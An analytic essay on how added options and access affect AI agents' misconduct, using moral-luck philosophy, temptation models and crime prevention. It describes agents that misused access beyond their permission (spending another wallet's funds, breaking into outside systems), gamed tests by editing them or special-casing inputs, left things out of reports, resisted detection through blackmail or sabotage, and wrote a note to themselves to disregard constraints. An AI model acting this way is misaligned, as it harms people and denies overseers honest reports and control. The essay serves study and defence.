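Extra time can have a similar effect to extra power. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw failures that the tests before its release had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model while it built new tests and monitoring. The simplest reading is that the failures revealed an existing disposition, since an agent that keeps trying for hours reaches options a short test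 never includes.

### Two people alike, and one occasion

If opportunity reveals a fixed disposition, two people with the same character can have very different records. The philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay *Moral Luck* (1979) discusses this problem, now known as *circumstantial moral luck*. Nagel imagines a concentration camp officer who might have lived harmlessly if the Nazis had never taken power. He also imagines a man who moved from Germany to Argentina for business in 1930 and lived harmlessly there, but who might have become a camp officer if he had stayed. We condemn only the officer, although neither man controlled the events that separated them.

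Suppose the clerk has a colleague with the same debts and the same inner cost *m*. The owner gives the key to only one of them, and she steals. It seems unfair to think worse of her than of the other, who would have done the same, but it also seems wrong to punish the other for a theft that never happened. One solution is to judge their characters separately from their actions, so that both clerks are equally dishonest but only one has done something she must answer for. Nagel thought the problem extended to judgements of character, because people don't choose their characters either.

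Nobody can check what a person's colleague would have done with the same opportunity, but we often can with AI agents, because a company may run thousands of copies of the same weights. Suppose it runs 1,000 copies and connects ten of them to a bank account, and one of the ten makes a forbidden payment. All 1,000 have the same disposition, so whatever we think about blame, the violation is evidence about every copy, including the 990 that had no access to the account. A shop that dismisses a dishonest clerk may hire an honest one, but a company that replaces the offending copy with another copy gets the same disposition again.

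### An option that does harm without being used

A clerk with a single fixed ranking of her options has no reason to turn down the key for fear that she might use it. An extra option is at worst useless to her, because she can ignore it. *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, models people who would rather not have the option.

They call an option set a *menu* and give each option *x* two values. Its value by the agent's considered standard, the one she would use to choose for herself in advance, is *u*(*x*). The strength of its pull when it is in front of her is *v*(*x*). The value of a menu *A* is

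*V*(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*),

where each maximum covers everything on the menu. When the time comes to choose, she picks the option with the highest *u* + *v*. The formula then subtracts the pull of the most tempting option, whether or not she picked it.

Suppose honest work has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and cheating has *u* = 0 and *v* = 6. If honest work is the only option, the menu is worth 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. If cheating is also available, the agent still chooses honest work, because its *u* + *v* is 10 and cheating's is 6, but the menu is now worth only 10 − 6 = 4. The agent does the same work but is 6 points worse off because it has to resist cheating.

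If cheating has *v* = 12 instead, the agent chooses it, by 12 to 10. The menu is then worth 12 − 12 = 0, the same as if cheating were the only option. Each extra point of temptation lowers the menu's value by one point until *v* reaches 10. Beyond that the value stays at zero, because the agent gives in and no longer loses value by resisting.

This agent would sacrifice up to 6 points ahead of time to remove the milder temptation and up to 10 to remove the stronger one. In the theorems of Turner and colleagues, by contrast, an extra option never lowers a position's value if everything else stays the same.

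Her choice from the menu doesn't show any of this, because an agent with no inner conflict can make the same choices. If that agent values honest work at 10, she works honestly when she values cheating at 6 and cheats when she values it at 12. We can tell the two agents apart by letting them choose between menus, since only the tempted agent will give up something to have cheating removed.

In this model, a tempting option that the agent doesn't choose lowers the value of every alternative by the same amount, so it can't change which of the others she prefers. The model therefore can't explain why some people in List's dictator games seem to have stopped giving money once they could also take it. It also can't represent how giving in today might make it easier to give in tomorrow, because *u* and *v* are fixed.

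### Whether an AI agent has two standards

Developers usually train a language model partly by rewarding answers that people approve of and partly by rewarding finished tasks. The model might learn two standards, which would conflict when it can finish a task only in a way that people would disapprove of.

The bank test by Yu and colleagues gives some support to this idea. Llama's written answers to plain requests always followed the bank's policy, but once it had the tool, its actions often broke it. Yet an agent with a single ranking could also behave this way, because describing a transfer and making one are different acts.

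An agent that knowingly breaks a rule also hasn't necessarily been tempted. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat on 12.6% of its tests, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. In at least half of those attempts, it had noticed the constraint and broke it anyway. That doesn't show the model was torn, since a driver can also notice a speed limit and ignore it without any inner conflict.

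Researchers could base a better test on Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Before a task begins, they could offer to disconnect the forbidden tool in return for a slightly lower score. An agent that cares only about its score would have no reason to accept, but one that expects to be tempted would. Researchers would still need to interpret acceptance carefully, because Yang and colleagues have shown that training can teach a model to prefer weaker tools, and such a model might accept out of habit.

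Researchers could also test whether resisting temptation burdens an agent. If resisting uses up effort, an agent that could cheat but doesn't should do its honest work worse than it would without the option. It's unclear what else the burden could be for a program. None of the office tests checked for either sign.

### The agent that spent someone else's test currency

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that a research model had spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization. This looks more like temptation than anything in those tests does. The incident happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it on 25 September (The Block, *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization*, 2026).

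An internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family had to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The task included publishing smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, to Sepolia, a network where developers practice before using the real Ethereum network. Publishing a contract there still costs a fee, but the currency has no market value. OpenAI "supplied no funded wallet and gave no permission" to spend from accounts that the agent found for itself, as quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*.

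The agent first tried to get free test currency through the official route and failed. It then turned to recovery phrases, the lists of words that generate a wallet's secret keys. Anyone who knows a wallet's phrase can spend its money. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that the agent wrote a script to check 362 addresses generated from phrases that developers commonly use. One address held enough to pay the fee.

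Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* gives the agent's written reasoning. The agent noted that the key was public and that anybody could steal the funds, and concluded, "We can deploy!" Then it asked, "But using public known key/funds ethically?" It answered that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and had no value, wrote "Fine", and spent them. In its final report, it said it had finished the task but did not say whose money had paid for it.

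The agent raised an ethical question but then decided that it could go ahead. If that decision was sincere, the agent wasn't acting against its own judgement when it spent the money. The case would then have revealed the standard it was applying, that taking something worthless does no harm. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, quoted by The Block, that the model relied on its own view of the harm instead of getting the owner's consent.

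The answer may instead have been an excuse the agent reached because it wanted to finish. The order of the reasoning hints at this, since "We can deploy!" came before the doubt. But a conscientious person may also work out how to do something before asking whether it's right.

Researchers could compare the two readings by rerunning the task with real money in the wallet. If the agent went ahead because the currency was worthless, it should now stop. If it goes ahead with a different justification, the justification probably doesn't determine what it does. Researchers could also ask a copy of the model, with no task to finish, whether it may spend from a wallet like this. If the copy answers no while the working agent still answers "Fine", that would be better evidence of two standards than the original reasoning.

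The omission in the agent's final report is also ambiguous. Engadget writes that the agent "hid the act", while OpenAI says only that it "did not disclose" where the money came from. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* speculates that the agent had already justified the act to itself and saw nothing left to explain. Such omissions are common, and Jha and colleagues found many in agents' final reports.

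Other cases show clearer signs of concealment. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with reports on six incidents. Martin (2026) writes in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that in one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself hidden notes as reminders to hide errors from users. The reasoning Protos quotes from the wallet case contains nothing similar.

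### How far to trust written reasoning

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in 2024, it wrote that such reasoning lets people "read the mind" of a model, assuming that it is "faithful and legible" (quoted in a comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*). Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the act. An agent could write down an ethical worry because people in its training data do so in similar situations, even if the worry had no chance of stopping the agent from acting.

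But a model's written reasoning becomes input for the words it produces next, so it can affect what the model does. Researchers could test this by restarting the agent just after its ethical question, with "Fine" replaced by "This isn't ours to spend". If the agent then stops, the reasoning was helping to decide, whereas if it spends the money anyway, something other than the written reasoning produced the decision.

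Without a test like that, the wallet case is fairly good evidence that the agent connected the act with ethics, and so didn't break the limit simply because the issue never came up. It is much weaker evidence of a conflict, and it comes from a single run. Outsiders also can't check the agent's claim that the funds were abandoned, because nobody has identified the owner and OpenAI has withheld the wallet's address and the amount.

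### Small lies that grow

The clerk's sum and the temptation model both assume that an agent's standards stay the same after it misbehaves. *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) tested this assumption in people. Participants looked at pictures of jars of coins and advised a partner, who had a worse view, on how much money each jar held. In some rounds, participants earned more if their partner guessed too high, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

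When exaggerating benefited them, participants exaggerated more as the rounds went on. Their options and incentives stayed the same, so neither a fixed ranking of those options nor a fixed temptation explains the increase. Practice alone can't explain it either, because exaggeration didn't increase when it helped only the partner at the participant's expense.

Some participants did the task in a brain scanner. The amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to dishonesty as they told more lies, and larger drops in this response tended to come before larger increases in dishonesty on the next decision. Garrett and colleagues suggest that people get used to the bad feeling that normally limits how much they lie. In the clerk's sum, *m* would fall each time she steals.

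However, participants may also have become more confident that nobody would punish them, which would lower *p* rather than *m*. The brain scans fit a fall in *m* better, but they show only a correlation. The experiment also followed one kind of lie over one session, so it can't show that people who exaggerate about coins become less honest elsewhere.

### Exploits that training rewards

Training that rewards a language model for misconduct can lead it to misbehave in new ways. In an early experiment at Anthropic, described in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, from flattering users about their politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the program that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%),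 although no earlier task had involved this. A model without the training never did so in 100,000 trials. The behavior was rare, and the researchers had designed the series to encourage it. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), similarly describes reward hacking as an escalating hierarchy.

Anthropic's next study found a much larger effect in more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information on how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in some of Anthropic's own coding environments, where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and sabotaging safety research. In 12% of trials in one test, it tried to weaken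 a tool for detecting cheating.

Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated this independently in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution was likely to fail. The instructions hinted at shortcuts, such as ending the program before any test could run. For comparison, they also trained the model on a version of the problems without the shortcuts.

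They then looked for misconduct unrelated to coding. In one scenario, the model worked as a trading assistant and could expand its role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. In another, it could use blackmail to stop its employer from installing a system that detects misaligned AI.

Misconduct in these and other scenarios rose as the models learned to use the shortcuts, but not in runs where the model never learned to use them. This suggests that a model has to use a shortcut and be rewarded for it before the shortcut changes the model, although chance, not the researchers, determined which runs learned to use them.

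The models' later behaviour also depended on how the training instructions described the shortcut. In some runs, the instructions said that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. These models used the shortcuts too, but afterwards they behaved about as well as models that had never learned them. This method is called *inoculation prompting*, and MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that it worked in their study. A model probably associates cheating with being a bad agent in general, so rewarding cheating also strengthens other bad behaviour unless the instructions separate the two. Similarly, a boxer can get better at hitting people without becoming more likely to do it in the street. However, Jose and Stastny acknowledge that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable improvement in the models they tested.

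Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea in advance, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it had learned to use the shortcuts, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. What the model said about cheating was a poor guide to how learning to cheat would change it. This is another reason to be careful with the word "Fine" in the wallet case.

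The study covers one model, with four or five runs in each condition, and another language model judged the results. It supports Anthropic's main finding but doesn't show how large the effect would be in newer models or in ordinary commercial training.

### Why one use leaves a model unchanged

A deployed model normally runs on fixed weights. Using an exploit successfully doesn't change those weights, so the model starts the next run with the same disposition. A model that uses an exploit in 1% of its runs will still use it at that rate after a thousand successes.

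Training works differently. In the method that Jose and Stastny used, the model attempts a problem several times and a program scores each attempt. The weights *w* then change, in simplified form, by

Δ*w* = η (*r* − *r̄*) ∇ log π(*a*).

Here *r* is the score of attempt *a*, *r̄* is the average score of the group, and η sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction of weight change that makes that attempt more likely. Suppose that seven honest attempts score 0 because the tests are wrong, and one exploit scores 1. The average is 1/8, so *r* − *r̄* is +7/8 for the exploit and −1/8 for each honest attempt. The model becomes more likely to use the exploit and less likely to try honestly. If no attempt uses the exploit, all eight score 0 and the weights don't change.

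Each step is small, but the steps add up. Suppose every round of training multiplies the odds of using the exploit by 1.5. A model that starts out using it 1% of the time would use it 7% of the time after five rounds, 57% after 12 and 97% after 20. Because the same weights produce the model's behaviour everywhere else, the effects can spread beyond coding.

People have no such divide between deployment and training. What the clerk does this week can affect who she is next week, so the lies in Garrett and colleagues' experiment could grow within a single session.

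The divide isn't perfect for models either. Within a run, an agent reads a record of what it has already done, and one small violation may make the next seem normal. Some agents also keep notes from one run to the next. Martin describes an unreleased OpenAI model that wrote instructions into its own notes, including one to disregard its constraints, and OpenAI found 27 affected notes. Such notes can change later behaviour without changing the weights. Developers may also train models on records of deployed agents, and those models would then learn from what succeeded in the past.

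The wallet incident happened during training, and nobody at OpenAI noticed it for three months. The press reports don't give the run's score, but if it was high, the training update would have made similar acts slightly more likely. The same concern applies to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because agents were already using a message board during its training.

### Which of these is corruption

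The word "corrupt" can describe an act or an agent. A clerk who steals from her employer has acted corruptly, whatever the explanation. But Acton wrote that power corrupts, which implies that power makes people worse.

Suppose someone is given the key to a safe and steals from it. If the key only revealed her disposition, it didn't corrupt her. Her record got worse, but she would have done the same a year earlier if she'd had the key. She is better described as "corruptible", which she already was before she had the key.

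Temptation is a harder case. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, an agent that gives in still holds the standard it failed to meet and would still prefer to have the option taken away, so it is weak rather than corrupt. Weakness starts to become corruption when the agent lowers the standard to escape the conflict, as when the clerk decides that the owner can afford the loss and goes on believing it. The wallet agent's "Fine" may have been a step of this kind. But the next run would begin with the old standard unless training reinforced that step or the agent kept a note of it.

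An agent has most clearly been corrupted when it has changed in a way that lasts and affects more than the original act. Garrett and colleagues' participants behaved increasingly badly during one session of one task, which suggests such a change but doesn't establish it. The models that learned to exploit coding tests meet both conditions, because the change is in their weights and made them behave worse in situations unrelated to code. But the opportunity alone didn't corrupt them. Training had to reward them for using it, and in Jose and Stastny's experiment one sentence presenting the exploit as acceptable prevented most of the damage.

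## Removing harmful options and adding legitimate ones

If a new option can make an agent misbehave when nothing about the agent has changed, removing that option should make it behave better. Governments and businesses have often removed such options for people, usually without trying to improve anyone's character.

### Making crime less worthwhile

*Situational crime prevention* means reducing crime by changing the settings in which it happens. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998) sorts its methods by four aims: making a crime harder, making it riskier, making it less rewarding and removing excuses for it. These aims match the terms of the clerk's sum. A steering lock raises *c*, the trouble of getting at the car. A security guard raises *p*, the chance of being caught. A car radio that the owner can take indoors lowers *g*, the gain. A roadside sign that shows drivers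 their speed makes speeding harder to ignore, which should raise *m* for those who mind. Most of these methods make the crime less worthwhile without removing the option.

Felson and Clarke call opportunity a "root cause" of crime because no crime can happen without it. But a necessary condition isn't always a root cause. Nobody can speed without a road, yet few people would call roads the root cause of speeding. A better test is whether crime falls when opportunities shrink and the people stay the same.

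Germany unintentionally provided such a test in 1980, when it introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse now risked attracting attention unless he had a helmet with him. Felson and Clarke give yearly theft counts, three of which are below.

| Year | Motorcycles | Cars | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 153,153 | 64,131 | 358,865 |
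| 1983 | 118,550 | 82,211 | 415,398 |
| 1986 | 54,208 | 70,245 | 301,890 |

Annual motorcycle thefts fell by about 99,000, or 65%, in six years. Over the same period, annual car thefts rose by only about 6,000 and bicycle thefts fell, so thefts of other vehicles seem to have replaced few of the motorcycle thefts.

By 1983 (the middle row), motorcycle thefts had fallen by about 35,000, while thefts of cars and bicycles together had risen by about 75,000. At that point, it could have looked as if the thieves had simply switched vehicles. All three kinds of theft fell over the next three years, so something other than helmets may have been reducing theft in general. But motorcycle thefts fell by 54% in those years, compared with 27% for bicycles and 15% for cars. Researchers also found falls in motorcycle theft after helmet laws in Britain, the Netherlands and India, which makes it less likely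 that the fall in Germany was a coincidence.

### Whether offenders go elsewhere

Critics of situational prevention say it only moves crime around, an effect criminologists call *displacement*. If opportunity determines only when and where people offend, blocking one crime should lead to another elsewhere.

Offenders do sometimes switch to another target when one is protected. When Britain required steering locks on new cars from 1971, thieves stole more of the older cars that didn't have them. But Felson and Clarke argue that offenders switch only if the new crime is worth the trouble. A shopper who occasionally steals from a supermarket is unlikely to start mugging pensioners because the supermarket has improved its security.

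Three reviews of the research, from Canada, the United States and the Netherlands, agreed that displacement of crime was less common and less complete than people had thought. The Dutch review, the largest, covered 55 studies. Of these, 22 found no displacement and 33 found some, but never as much as the crime prevented. Researchers can count displaced crimes only in the places and categories they think to check, so these studies may miss some. But crime sometimes also fell in nearby places that had no new measures, and a study that ignores those places will understate the benefit.

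If people's preferences stay fixed, we should expect partial displacement. People who lose their favourite option take their second favourite, which may or may not be a crime. For example, a young man who wants to get home at night might rank stealing a motorcycle first, walking second and stealing a car third. Another might rank stealing a car second and walking third. If stealing a motorcycle becomes too risky and their preferences stay the same, the first man walks and the second steals a car.

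### Giving a program only what it needs

Computer scientists arrived at a similar remedy mainly by thinking about mistakes. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) state the principle of *least privilege*, under which every program and every user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an error, makes improper uses of a privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to check if something goes wrong. These benefits don't depend on a program having bad aims, so the principle applies to an AI agent whatever its disposition.

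A related principle is to start with no access and add permissions, rather than start with full access and add prohibitions. An administrator who forgets a permission soon hears from a user who can't do their work, whereas a forgotten prohibition leaves a harmful act possible and may go unnoticed. OpenAI had this problem in July 2026, when it blocked the weaknesses it had found but an agent still started a new message board.

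Suppose a company wants an agent to pay invoices that managers have approved. The agent needs to see the approved invoices and choose which to pay next. It doesn't need to enter amounts or account numbers, or edit the ledger, because the payment system can copy the details from the approved record and add a ledger entry when the money leaves. If managers are slow to approve invoices, the company can give the agent a button that sends them a standard reminder, rather than an email account, which would let it do much more. With these tools, an agent that wants suppliers paid and an agent that wants invoices marked as paid will both pay the approved invoices.

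Withholding broad tools is more reliable than telling the agent to use them sparingly, because instructions can lose their effect during a long task. Yang and colleagues found that such instructions did only a little to keep agents from using stronger tools once the weaker ones had started to fail. Anthropic replayed parts of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, inserting a message that restated which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work followed the message.

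Least privilege still leaves room for judgement, because what is "necessary" depends on how someone describes the job. For example, a job described as "keeping suppliers happy" requires more access than one described as "paying approved invoices". Saltzer and Schroeder say their principles work best as warnings and aren't absolute rules.

### Coding tasks with no honest solution

So far the remedy has been to take options away. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested both removing options and adding one, using coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

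Programmers often check code with *unit tests*, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. The researchers took 103 hard programming puzzles from one existing collection and 349 repairs to real software projects from another. They made the tests contradict each task's written description. For example, if the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, a test might have "not prime" as the expected answer for 7. In the *one-off* version, they changed one expected answer. In the *conflicting* version, they added a test with a different expected answer for the same input as an existing test.

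Code that follows the description fails an altered test, so an agent that passes must have violated the description. For the repair tasks, the researchers confirmed that the original, correct repair failed the altered tests. They told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

The eight models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, often cheated anyway. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that returned a special answer for the tested input, counted the test's calls so that it could give a different answer the second time, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything. On the conflicting repair tasks, editing tests made up more than 79% of the Claude models' cheating, while GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods.

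The researchers then changed what agents could do. The percentages in the table are for the conflicting repair tasks.

| What the agent could do | Cheating on impossible tasks | Honest work on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit the tests | GPT-5 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, o3 49% | Baseline |
| Read the tests but not edit them | Lower, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | Close to baseline |
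| Neither read nor edit the tests | Near zero | Worse |
| Read and edit the tests, or stop and report a problem | GPT-5 9%, o3 12%, with a much smaller fall for Claude Opus 4.1 | Slightly worse |

Making the tests read-only worked best on Claude Opus 4.1 because editing them was its main way of cheating. Displacement seems to have been incomplete here too, since read-only tests would have made little difference if the model had switched to the other three methods every time. But Zhong and colleagues also undid any edits before scoring, so we can't tell from this result how many agents still tried to edit the tests.

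Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but it also took away information that honest agents use. An agent that can't see a test can't check its assumptions against it.

### Adding a way to stop

The last row of the table shows the effect of giving agents an extra option. The original instructions already told them to stop if a test was wrong, but the program running the task gave them no way to do so. After each failed submission, it returned the errors and waited for another attempt. In the new version, an agent could submit a set phrase asking for human help, which immediately ended the task.

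The clerk's sum suggests why this might work. As in the office tests, cheating is worth *G* − *m*, where *G* is the value of passing and *m* is how much the agent minds cheating, and continuing to fail is worth zero. If *G* is 100 and *m* is 70, cheating is worth 30, so the agent cheats. If it can also report the problem, and values doing so at 40, it reports instead, even though it minds cheating as much as before. An agent with an *m* of 10 would still cheat, because cheating would be worth 90 to it.

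GPT-5's fall from 54% to 9% may have other explanations. Reporting ends the task early, which leaves fewer chances to cheat, but this probably accounts for little of the fall, because allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate only from 33% to 38%. Mentioning a way to report errors may also have made agents more alert to errors.

It's less clear why the option had so little effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In one example, the model justified following a faulty test as a way to keep the software compatible with older code. If it often reasoned like this, it may not have treated faulty tests as problems to report.

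These results suggest that which options an agent has matters more than how many. Cheating fell both when Zhong and colleagues removed the option of editing tests and when they added the option of reporting a problem. Yet on the repair tasks, agents with a fuller set of tools generally cheated more than agents with only a command line. In *Instrumental Choices*, giving agents an approved way to report an obstacle also reduced forbidden shortcuts.

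Changing the instructions also affected cheating. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with the strictest ones. On the repair tasks, though, stricter instructions reduced its cheating only from 66% to 54%, far less than the reporting option did.

Giving an agent a way to stop helps only if it works. Anthropic has described a fourth incident in its hacking tests, from January 2026, which it found after disclosing the first three. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it couldn't finish and tried to abort the task. The abort command failed because of a mistake in the test's set-up. The model tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it kept looking for the target, broke into an outside organisation's machine and read someone's personal information. We can't know that a working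 command would have prevented this, but the task would have ended before the break-in.

### Limits announced in August 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes the company made after the incidents of that summer. By default, its hacking tests now run in an isolated environment without internet access, connected only to the model itself. Testers must check this before every evaluation. Anthropic has asked outside organisations to do the same if they test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. It also kept some high-risk training environments paused until staff could review them or better controls were ready.

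The post also lists wider security work, most of which came before the July incidents. The company's computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder would recommend. Fewer people and automated accounts have permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data.

Other changes deal with the agent's legitimate options. Testers must confirm that a task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when it doesn't. They must also tell the agent what it may and may not do, with instructions such as "You should not access the internet". A false statement that there is no internet access, like the one in the prompts for the July incidents, may encourage a model to treat real websites as simulated.

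Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. That is very likely true, and the opportunity explanation predicts it. But it doesn't show what the same models would do the next time somebody connects a machine to the internet by mistake.

### What a restricted agent's record tells us

A restricted agent is less useful. The agents that couldn't see the tests did worse on honest coding tasks. The narrow invoice agent can't correct a supplier's account number, even when the error is obvious and a payment is overdue. As with the manager's stock orders, a limit can be best overall and still sometimes prevent the right action.

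Removing an option also makes it harder to find out whether an agent would misuse it. Suppose a company thinks its agent is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful agent never misuses a bank account, while a careless one misuses it in 20% of runs with access. After 1,000 clean runs without access, the company should still consider the two equally likely, because neither agent could have misused the account. After only 20 clean runs with access, the chance that the agent is careless falls to about 1%, because a careless agent would complete 20 clean runs only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01).

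Someone who had watched GPT-5 only with the tests hidden would have seen almost no cheating, but the same model cheated in more than half of the conflicting repair tasks when it could read and edit the tests. Records of blocked attempts help somewhat, because an attempted violation is also evidence. But an agent can't try to use a tool it doesn't have, and it may not try something it knows is blocked.

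So a clean record under a restriction is a poor reason to remove the restriction, and if the agent is doing its job well enough, it is a reason to keep it. Companies may be tempted to remove the restriction anyway, because a year without incidents looks like good behaviour.

### What would justify wider access

Better evidence would come from tests in which the forbidden act appears to work and the agent has a reason to commit it. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not predict misconduct as serious as the incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since built simulated exercises with no permitted solution and tested several models on them.

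In one exercise, each model had to find a hidden piece of data that it could reach only by going outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably too high, because the AI system running the exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour.

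They are also hard to apply to the real world. The two newer models did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. Such a model might stop if it believed that real people were involved. Or it might convince itself that a real system was fake, which Anthropic now thinks is roughly what Mythos 5 did. Researchers can't test this with real harm, so they need more convincing simulations.

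Good results in one kind of test may not carry over to another either. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape a simulated sandbox, even when it couldn't finish its coding and data tasks any other way, but it did severe harm in a third of the hacking runs.

The evidence should therefore match the access a company is thinking of granting. Suppose it wants to let the invoice agent correct the ledger. It could first run the agent many times on a realistic copy of the accounts, where false entries succeed and some invoices can't be paid honestly. Half the runs could include a way to report the problem and half could leave it out, because a real report may go unanswered on a busy day. If the agent behaves well in both, the company could let it make small corrections to the real ledger that a manager can reverse, and widen the limit gradually. Each step would give the agent a new chance to misbehave while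 keeping the possible loss small. A clean record would support letting the agent correct the ledger, but it would be weak evidence for also giving it access to the bank account.
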